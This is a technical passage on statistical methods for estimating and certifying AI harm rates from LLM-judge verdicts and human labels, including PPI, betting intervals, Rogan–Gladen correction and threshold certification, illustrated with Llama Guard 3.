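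Without a limit on the outcomes, no useful interval has this guarantee. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this for averages of quantities that can be arbitrarily large, such as the financial damage an answer causes. For any distribution and any number v, we can add an outcome that is extremely improbable but so large that the average becomes v. A sample of 50 almost certainly misses the new outcome, so the data look the same as before. But an interval that is valid for every distribution must still contain v at least 95% of the time. This holds for every v, so the interval must be wide enough to contain any given number at least 95% of the time.

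If a judge's predictions lie between 0 and 1, its residuals lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators who randomly choose which items to label can therefore obtain an interval that is valid for any number of labels and any such judge, but this guarantee makes the interval wider.

### Exact bounds on misses and false alarms

For a yes-or-no judge, the harm rate equals the share of responses the judge flags, plus the share it misses, minus the share it flags wrongly. The evaluator knows the first share and can put upper limits on the other two with the Clopper–Pearson method. If each upper limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, both hold at least 95% of the time.

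With 50 labels and no disagreements, the upper limit u for each kind of error solves

(1 − u)⁵⁰ = 0.025

which gives u = 7.1%. Adding this to the judge's 6.25% gives an upper limit of 13.4% for the harm rate. Subtracting it gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0%. An evaluator who wants to use lower limits on the two errors as well must divide the 5% among four limits, which raises the upper limit here to 14.6%.

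With so few human labels, the evaluator can guarantee about as much from the labels alone as with the judge added. A sample with no disagreements contains about two harmful responses on average, and the exact interval for 2 out of 50 runs from 0.5% to 13.7%.

If the judge has graded only a sample from a wider population, the share it flags is uncertain too. The evaluator can use a small part of the 5% error probability for an exact interval for that share. This interval will be narrow if the judge has graded many thousands of responses.

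### Empirical Bernstein and betting intervals

The exact bounds need a judge that answers yes or no. Two other methods also handle judges that report probabilities. The *empirical Bernstein* interval, in the version of Maurer and Pontil (2009), adds a safety term to a margin based on the sample variance s²:

margin = √(2s² × ln(4/δ)/n) + 7R × ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here δ is the allowed failure rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval, and R is the range of the outcome, which is 2 for a residual. The second term protects against rare large residuals that are absent from the sample. It shrinks like 1/n, so it hardly matters in very large samples, but with 50 labels it is 42 percentage points.

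*Betting intervals*, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024) developed for bounded outcomes, are usually narrower. To test a candidate harm rate, the evaluator imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new residual at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If it is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar, so the chance of ever reaching 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. The evaluator uses two such gamblers, one betting that the true rate is lower than the candidate and the other that it is higher, and rejects the candidate if either reaches 40 dollars. The interval contains every candidate that is not rejected. The gamblers may use only earlier labels to choose each stake.

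A gambler who always stakes the maximum when testing a candidate 7.1 points above the judge's rate reaches 40 dollars after 50 labels without a disagreement, which reproduces the exact bound. A single miss, however, would wipe out the gambler's money. Staking half the maximum avoids this but raises the upper limit to 19.5%.

The table compares the methods on the sample of 50 with no disagreements and on a typical sample of 200 that contains one miss, four false alarms and nine harmful responses in all. For simplicity, the calculations assume that responses were drawn with replacement, which makes the intervals slightly too wide.

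| Method | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, with judge | 6.25% to 6.25% | 2.6% to 6.9% |
| Exact bounds on misses and false alarms | 0% to 13.4% | 1.2% to 9.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0% to 48% | 0% to 18.3% |
| Betting, half the maximum stake | 0% to 19.5% | 0.4% to 9.0% |
| Exact, human labels alone | 0.5% to 13.7% | 2.1% to 8.4% |

In both samples, the exact interval from human labels alone is narrower than every guaranteed interval that uses the judge. An evaluator with a few hundred labels who insists on guaranteed coverage may therefore do best to ignore the judge. Part of the extra width comes from the methods. The exact bounds that use the judge allow for the worst case on misses and on false alarms separately, although the two are unlikely to occur together. Even in large samples, a betting interval with the best fixed stake extends about 2.7 standard errors either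 side, compared with 1.96 for the exact binomial interval. The judge must therefore roughly halve the variance for the betting interval to be as narrow as the binomial one, and Llama Guard 3 barely does so.

An evaluator could do better by testing pairs of miss and false-alarm rates jointly, using a test based on their difference, and keeping every pair compatible with the sample. This takes more computation, but the resulting interval approaches the width of the Wald interval as the number of labels grows.

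Guaranteed coverage requires more labels when labelling probabilities are unequal. If a labelling probability can be as low as 0.01, the range R of the weighted residuals grows from 2 to 200, and the empirical Bernstein interval is too wide to be useful at any realistic sample size. Evaluators who want guaranteed coverage should keep every labelling probability well above zero, or label at random within a few large groups and bound the error in each group separately.

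### Adding two invented disagreements

A simpler adjustment gives up the guarantee but works well in this example. Arawjo points out that PPI treats perfect agreement in the labelled sample as proof of a perfect judge, and that evalstats had no safeguard against this at the time of writing. The suggested stopgap is to add two invented items to the labelled sample, one miss and one false alarm, and to disclose them. They cancel in the average residual but give it some variance. With 50 real labels and no disagreements, the standard error becomes

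√((2/52)/52) = 2.7 percentage points

and the interval runs from 0.9% to 11.6%.

Adding the two items to every sample, whether or not it contains disagreements, gives the *Bonett–Price interval*. Statisticians use it to compare two yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, and an average residual is such a comparison. In Arawjo's simulations of these comparisons, with samples of up to 100, the interval's coverage averaged 97.9% and was at least 91.7% in every setting. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged 78.1%.

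For Llama Guard 3 on the population of 1,040, coverage is above 99% with 50 or 100 labels and about 98.5% with 200. In a typical sample of 200, the interval runs from 2.2% to 7.3%, so using the judge now gives a narrower interval than using human labels alone. This method looks like the best practical choice for a few hundred labels, although its coverage isn't guaranteed to reach 95% for every judge.

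Arawjo's tests of PPI itself are less informative about rare harms. They covered nine significance tests with 15, 30 or 80 human labels per simulated data set and several kinds of judge bias. At a nominal 5% level, the corrected tests rejected true hypotheses between 4.4% and 5.3% of the time on average, compared with 15% to 17% without correction. The rejection rate reached 12.5% in the worst single scenario. These averages are for continuous scores and five-point ratings. The representative yes-or-no outcome in the simulations had a standard deviation of 0.5, which means a rate of 50%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels and refuses to report results below 15, but the Llama Guard 3 example shows that even 50 can be far too few when disagreements are rare.

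### More judge verdicts do not fix the standard error

Extra judge verdicts do not reveal more of the judge's mistakes. Chen, Bai and Zhu (2026), in *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove a related result for linear regression. They consider n labelled observations with normally distributed errors, a model with d coefficients, and an unlabelled set that repeats the labelled inputs any number of times. The coverage of a nominal 95% Wald interval for the intercept is then at most

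2F(1.96 × √((n − d)/n)) − 1

where F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with n − d degrees of freedom. This is always below 95%. With 50 labels, the limit is 93.9% for 2 coefficients and 86% for 20, and adding unlabelled data does not raise it. The cause is that the formula underestimates the residual variance when it has few labels per coefficient, and then uses a normal quantile as if that variance were known.

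In simulations with five times as many unlabelled as labelled observations, the Wald interval around Chen and colleagues' estimator covered the true value 73.8% of the time with 50 labels and 2 coefficients. Coverage rose to 92.7% with 500 labels and 94.6% with 2,000. These figures are for regression coefficients and a single estimator, so they do not predict the coverage of an interval for a harm rate. But Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that a Wald interval can undercover even when the outcomes are normally distributed and the estimate is unbiased.

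### Repeated attempts on the same prompt

Evaluators often run each prompt several times because a model's replies vary. If some prompts nearly always elicit harm and others almost never do, ten replies to one prompt provide much less information about other prompts than one reply to each of ten prompts. Treating all the replies as independent then makes the interval too narrow.

With k replies per prompt, the effective number of independent replies is roughly

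total replies / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. Arawjo found a median ρ of about 0.75 in a collection of results from six models on nine benchmarks, with five runs each. If harmful replies were correlated this strongly, 1,000 replies to 100 prompts would count as about 129. A nominal 95% interval that treated them as 1,000 would cover the rate for the wider population of prompts only about 52% of the time.

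The debiased estimator has the same problem when the judge repeats its mistakes. A judge that misunderstands a prompt may misgrade all ten replies to it. If humans label every reply to 20 randomly chosen prompts, the evaluator has 200 labels but may have little more information about the judge's errors than 20 labels would give.

The remedy is to average the residuals for each prompt and treat each average as one observation, so that n is the number of labelled prompts. Merad and colleagues include this method in GLIDE, together with a sampler that selects whole groups for labelling. Their rule of thumb that n should be at least 50 then means at least 50 labelled prompts. If the judge has graded only a sample of prompts from a wider population, the variance of its average grade should also be based on the number of prompts. Spreading the human labels across many prompts is usually better,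 for example by labelling one reply to each of 200 prompts.

This correction is unnecessary if the evaluator is estimating the rate for a fixed set of replies and draws individual replies from that set at random. The random draw is then the only source of sampling error, however similar the replies are.

### Looking at the results while labels arrive

A 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Teams often compute the interval after each batch of labels instead, and stop when it excludes some threshold, such as a harm rate of 5%. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that, for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one miss is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. This probability approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

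The risk grows faster when a team monitors a deployed model and computes a separate interval from each week's data. Over 50 independent weeks, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 95% intervals misses the true rate, even if the model doesn't change.

The easiest remedy is to fix the number of labels and compute the interval once. A team that wants to look five times can plan the looks in advance and use 99% intervals, so that the chance of any of the five missing the true value is at most 5%. If the team doesn't limit the number of looks in advance, it needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability.

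GLIDE provides one for monitoring a harm rate that should stay below a threshold. After t batches, it computes the average R of the batch estimates and the sum v of their squared standard errors. The lower limit for the average harm rate is

R − √( [2(vη² + 1)/(t²η²)] × ln(1 + √(vη² + 1)/(2δ)) )

where δ is the total probability of a false alarm over all looks, and η is a constant, chosen in advance, that determines when the limit is tightest. The monitor raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the limit lies about 2.8 standard errors below the average at its tightest, compared with 1.64 for a one-sided limit that the team computes only once. Using the judge reduces the batch standard errors, so the monitor detects a real increase sooner.

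Merad and colleagues warn that a long stable period delays detection of a later change, because the average includes every earlier batch. They suggest averaging only recent batches if a team mainly wants to detect changes. Their guarantee also requires each batch estimate to be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a batch of 50 labels contains one disagreement or none.

Betting intervals avoid this last problem because the limit on a gambler's chance of reaching 40 dollars applies to the entire sequence of bets. Evaluators can therefore check the interval after every label and stop whenever they like. They must still label the responses in random order. If annotators take the easy ones first, the early labels are not a random sample, and an interval computed from them can be biased.

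## Modelling the judge's error rates instead

The debiased estimator measures the judge's average error and removes it, whatever mix of misses and false alarms produced it. An older approach, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests, estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and uses those rates to infer the true rate from the judge's verdicts. Its advocates in AI evaluation argue that evaluators can use the error rates to see what is wrong with a judge. They also argue that human labels collected once can correct many evaluations if the error rates stay the same from one evaluation to the next.

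### Working back from the flag rate

The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its *specificity*, c, is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the harm rate is θ, the share of all responses that the judge flags is

g = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

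θ = (g + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

The evaluator takes g from the judge's verdicts on all responses and estimates s and c from the *calibration set*, which humans have also labelled.

For Llama Guard 3 on Wan and colleagues' data, g is 6.25%, s is 45/48, or 0.938, and c is 972/992, or 0.980. The formula gives 0.0423/0.9173, or 4.6%, which is the human rate.

When harms are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the specificity. If the evaluator put the specificity at 96% instead of 98%, the estimate would fall to 2.5%, and at 93% it would be negative. A two-point error in the sensitivity would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

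If the calibration set is a random sample of the responses being evaluated, the method needs no assumption about how the judge errs. The two rates are then averages over that population, and the estimate approaches the true harm rate as the number of labels grows, unless s + c = 1.

### The cost of dividing by a small number

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this estimator for language-model judges. Its approximate variance is

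[ g(1 − g)/N + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

where N is the number of responses that only the judge graded, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration labels, and J = s + c − 1 is *Youden's J*. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has a J of 0, and the variance grows without limit as J approaches that value.

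The table gives standard errors calculated for a harm rate of 5%, 200 random human labels and unlimited judge verdicts. Human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.54 percentage points.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen | Debiased, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.72 points | 0.65 points |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.71 points | 1.15 points |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.65 points | 1.33 points |
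| 80% | 0.60 | 4.71 points | 1.46 points |
| 60% | 0.20 | 17.3 points | 1.53 points |

When 5% of responses are harmful, even a judge that is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses makes this estimator worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 95.8% on both to help at that harm rate, compared with 85.4% at a harm rate of 50% and 99.0% at 1%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

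Some algebra in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains the gap between the last two columns. The Rogan–Gladen estimate equals

(average human label in the calibration set) + (1/J) × (judge's flag rate on the new responses − its flag rate on the calibration set)

This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J on the judge. That weight is at least 1 for any judge better than chance. It rises as the judge gets worse, while the weight that minimises the variance falls towards zero. For Llama Guard 3, 1/J is 1.09 and the variance-minimising weight is 0.69. With 200 random labels from a large population, weighting by 1/J gives a standard error of 1.13 points, compared with 1.05 for a weight of 1.

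*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this ordering is general. When the items to label are chosen at random, the samples are large, and the yes-or-no judge is imperfect but better than chance, Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than plain PPI, whose variance is never smaller than that of PPI++ with the best weight. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

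The same paper tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots. Each pair had 414 to 494 comparisons, and the methods used human preferences for about 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits, nominal 90% intervals from PPI++ covered the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals covered it every time but were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates.

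Modelling the judge's error rates can match the precision of PPI++ in large samples if s, c and θ are fitted jointly by *maximum likelihood*, as the paper also did. This method chooses the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Rogan–Gladen loses precision because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the harm rate directly.

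A small calibration set may contain no misses or no false alarms, which makes the judge look perfect. Lee and colleagues therefore add one invented success and one invented failure to the counts used to estimate each of the two rates. For the typical sample of 200 used earlier, with nine harmful responses, one miss and four false alarms, their 95% interval is 2.0% to 8.0%, slightly wider than the Bonett–Price interval of 2.2% to 7.3%.

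### Labels that can be used again

The strongest argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it can work even when the calibration set is not a random sample. Teams often keep one labelled collection for years, and it may contain a far higher share of harmful responses than ordinary traffic does. Lee and colleagues assume that, apart from chance, the judge's verdict depends only on the human label. Under this assumption, sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of harmful responses changes.

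Suppose a team has an archive of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses on which Llama Guard 3 makes errors at its usual rates. The archive contains more misses than false alarms, so the average residual is +2.1 points. Adding this to the flag rate of 6.25% gives a debiased estimate centred on 8.4%, well above the true 4.6%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate centres on about 4.6%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Without collecting any new labels, the team gets the same precision as it would from 200 fresh random labels without a judge.

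Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true rate at 50% in the evaluation and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their estimator stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. PPI's bias at either extreme is 10 percentage points, calculated from the formula for the average residual.

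The weak shadow variable method relies on the same assumption, which fails if the judge's verdict affects which responses humans label. A team that labels only flagged responses would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 0%, so the formula would divide by zero.

Lee and colleagues also suggest running a pilot with about ten harmful and ten harmless labels, then choosing the mix of calibration labels to shorten the interval. For Llama Guard 3, their rule gives about 8.5 harmless labels for each harmful one, but with 200 labels this lowers the standard error only from 1.13 to 1.12 points.

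### How stable are the error rates?

A judge has the same sensitivity across data sets only if all harmful responses are equally easy to recognise, or if the mix of easy and hard ones stays the same. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but the responses can still differ. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt may affect the judge differently across data sets, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

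The HarmBench classifier clearly violates the assumption, because it missed a far larger share of harmful responses from Llama-3 than from Llama-2. It flagged only 10 Llama-3 responses, so it caught at most 10 of that model's 26 harmful responses, a sensitivity of at most 38%. At least 17 of its 27 correct flags were therefore on Llama-2's 22 harmful responses, a sensitivity of at least 77%.

If an evaluator measured the classifier's error rates on Llama-2 and reused them for Llama-3, the estimate for Llama-3 would be between 0.9% and 1.7%, depending on how the classifier's six false alarms were divided between the models. Llama-3 would look much safer than Llama-2, whose rate is 4.2%, even though the human rate for Llama-3 is 5.0%.

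Accuracy also varies with the type of attack. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that attacks a model in many ways and reports how often each attack succeeds. The paper compared Garak's default evaluators, most of which match text patterns, with a language-model judge on the same responses from three models. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% of responses in one attack category to 97% in another, and exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories.

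Different harm rates alone could produce such a wide range only if the two evaluators disagreed on nearly all the harmful responses and almost none of the harmless ones, or the reverse. So if error rates were constant, at least one evaluator would have to be very poor. Erez and colleagues measured accuracy mainly against another language model, GPT-5.2, which they checked against some human labels. By that measure, replacing the default evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. The disagreement figures are firmer evidence because they don't depend on which evaluator was right.

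Preference data also suggest this, though less firmly. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, GPT-4o-mini compared replies from Claude Opus 4 with those of three other models. Its estimated specificity was 74% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% against Qwen3-235B. Each estimate is based on only about 25 comparisons, so part of the variation may be due to chance.

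### A comparison that points the wrong way

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the bias from reusing an old model's error rates for a new one. If θ is the new model's harm rate, then with many labels

bias = [ θ × (s_new − s_old) − (1 − θ) × (c_new − c_old) ] / J_old

When harms are rare, a small change in the judge's specificity can badly bias the estimate. Suppose the new model's harm rate is 1%, the judge's sensitivity is 90% on both models, and its specificity is 99% on the old model but 98% on the new one. The estimate then centres on 2.1%, more than twice the true rate, and more calibration labels from the old model would not remove this bias.

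The paper's simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. When J is 0.3 on both, the judge's raw scores shrink the gap to J times its true size, or 1.5 points. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration corrects this, but its bias grows with the difference in J between the models. When J differs by 0.3, Rogan–Gladen has larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from each model stays near its stated coverage throughout.

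The paper then compares two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The answer key supplies the true labels. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions was used for calibration. Rogan–Gladen used Qwen's labels for both models, while PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

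| Subject, judge | True difference | Judge alone | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
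| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

In biology, shared calibration made a small advantage for Gemma look like a large and certain disadvantage. It made the uncorrected comparison worse in every row. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the biology intervals then ran from about −64 points to at least +35.

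In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. With twice as many labels, its intervals excluded the true value for both judges. The paper connects this to the poor quality of the judges. An unlucky draw is at least as likely an explanation, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is weak, and all the biology results come from one random division of the questions, which provides little evidence about coverage.

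### What the two diagnostics can establish

The paper recommends reporting J for each model and ΔJ, the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A low J means that corrected estimates will be unstable. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the judge's error rates differ between the models, and using the same rates for both is unjustified. Both problems appeared in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen.

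An interval that includes zero does not show that sharing a calibration is safe, as the paper says. In maths, both intervals for ΔJ included zero but were too wide to exclude differences that mattered, and shared calibration gave a confident answer with the wrong sign.

ΔJ can also miss changes in the judge's error rates, however many labels are collected, because it adds the change in sensitivity to the change in specificity and the two can cancel. If a judge becomes stricter on a new model, catching 5 points more of the harmful responses but also flagging 5 points more of the harmless ones, ΔJ is zero, but the bias is 5 points divided by J. In engineering, the interval for Mistral Large's ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.04, which includes zero, but its specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma, with an interval from 7 to 25 points. Evaluators should therefore compare the two rates separately.

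Both checks need labels from the new model, which could instead be used to compute a correction for that model directly. The paper acknowledges that this offsets part of the reduction in labelling. It suggests sharing labels once an evaluator has established that a judge is stable for a given set of models, but the next model released will not be in that set.

### Certifying that harm is below a threshold

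Safety decisions often need a yes or no, such as whether the harm rate is below 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate the threshold for harm into a threshold for the judge's flag rate. If the harm rate were exactly t, the judge would flag a share

g_t = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

They certify the model if the observed flag rate falls below

g_t − 1.645 × √( g_t(1 − g_t)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ )

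The square root allows for sampling error in the flag rate and in both estimated error rates. It is meant to give a model whose harm rate is t or higher no more than a 5% chance of being certified.

For example, with the same typical sample of 200 labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, a harm rate of 10% would produce a flag rate of about 10.8%, and allowing for error lowers the cut-off to 8.4%. Llama Guard 3's flag rate is 6.25%, below the cut-off, so the evaluator certifies that the harm rate is below 10%.

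Feng and colleagues' guarantee is only approximate, although they describe it as holding for finite samples. Their theorem bounds the chance of a false certificate by 5% plus a remainder of order 1/√N + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀. The guarantee is weakest when harms are rare. With nine harmful labels, 1/√m₁ is 0.33, and the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies it.

The error can be substantial. Suppose a judge flags 70% of harmful responses and no harmless ones, the harm rate equals the 5% threshold, and the calibration set contains 10 harmful responses. With unlimited judge verdicts, the procedure certifies the model whenever the judge has flagged at least 9 of the 10. This happens 15% of the time, three times the stated rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or calibration sets are tiny, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson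 bounds as a future fix. Such problems are much less likely in their main simulation, which used 100 labels and a 25% threshold.

They also report that tests based on PPI usually certify safe models more often than their own test does, but they defend their method because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes. An evaluator can get both benefits by publishing the estimated error rates next to a PPI interval.

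If the calibration set is a random sample from the same population, the test requires only that the judge flag harmful responses more often than harmless ones, which can be checked using the labels. When labels are reused for a new model, the judge's error rates must be the same on that model as in the calibration set. If the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new model, the model will look safer than it is. Suppose the judge catches 94% of harmful responses in both sets, but its false-alarm rate is 4% in the calibration set and 2% on the new model. With unlimited data, a test meant to certify harm rates below 1% would then certify the new model if its harm rate were below about 3.2%.

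### Bounding the error rates in advance

Evaluators sometimes have a rough idea of a judge's error rates from earlier work. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds this knowledge into the likelihood method. The estimates are still the values of θ, s and c that make the data most probable, but the error rates must lie within stated bounds.

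Without bounds, the method performed about as well as PPI++ in their experiments, as the theory predicts. With correct bounds, it had a lower mean squared error than every other practical method they tested, especially with few labels or a poor judge. In one test on toxic comments, with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, they took the bounds from a different data set. The judge's sensitivity was 94.8% on that data set and 93.9% on the target data, and its false-alarm rates were 6.3% and 5.3%. The borrowed bounds worked well, but the judge's error rates on the two data sets were unusually close. If the harm rate were 1%, even that one-point difference in false-alarm rates would be as large as the harm rate itself.

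Wrong bounds cause a bias that extra judge verdicts cannot remove. When Shen and colleagues centred narrow bounds far from the true rates, the estimation error matched or exceeded that of PPI++. Wider bounds were more robust but saved less. These experiments measure the accuracy of the estimates, not the coverage of intervals, so they do not show that a certificate based on the method would be valid.

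For Llama Guard 3, suppose an evaluator assumes a sensitivity between 85% and 100% and a false-alarm rate between 3% and 5%, but the false-alarm rate is really 2%. With far more judge verdicts than labels, the flag rate of 6.25% restricts the estimate to between 1.3% and 4.0%, which excludes the true harm rate of 4.6%. Bounds wide enough to be safe barely narrow the estimate at such low harm rates. If the evaluator allows each error rate to be up to 5 points from its true value, the flag rate is compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 7%.

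Human labels can show that an assumed bound is wrong, but only if there are many of them. A random sample of 200 responses would contain about 190 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 would raise false alarms on about four of these, whereas the assumed minimum false-alarm rate of 3% implies about six. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 2,000 responses labelled harmless. With that many randomly sampled labels, the debiased estimator has a standard error of about 0.3 points and needs no bounds.
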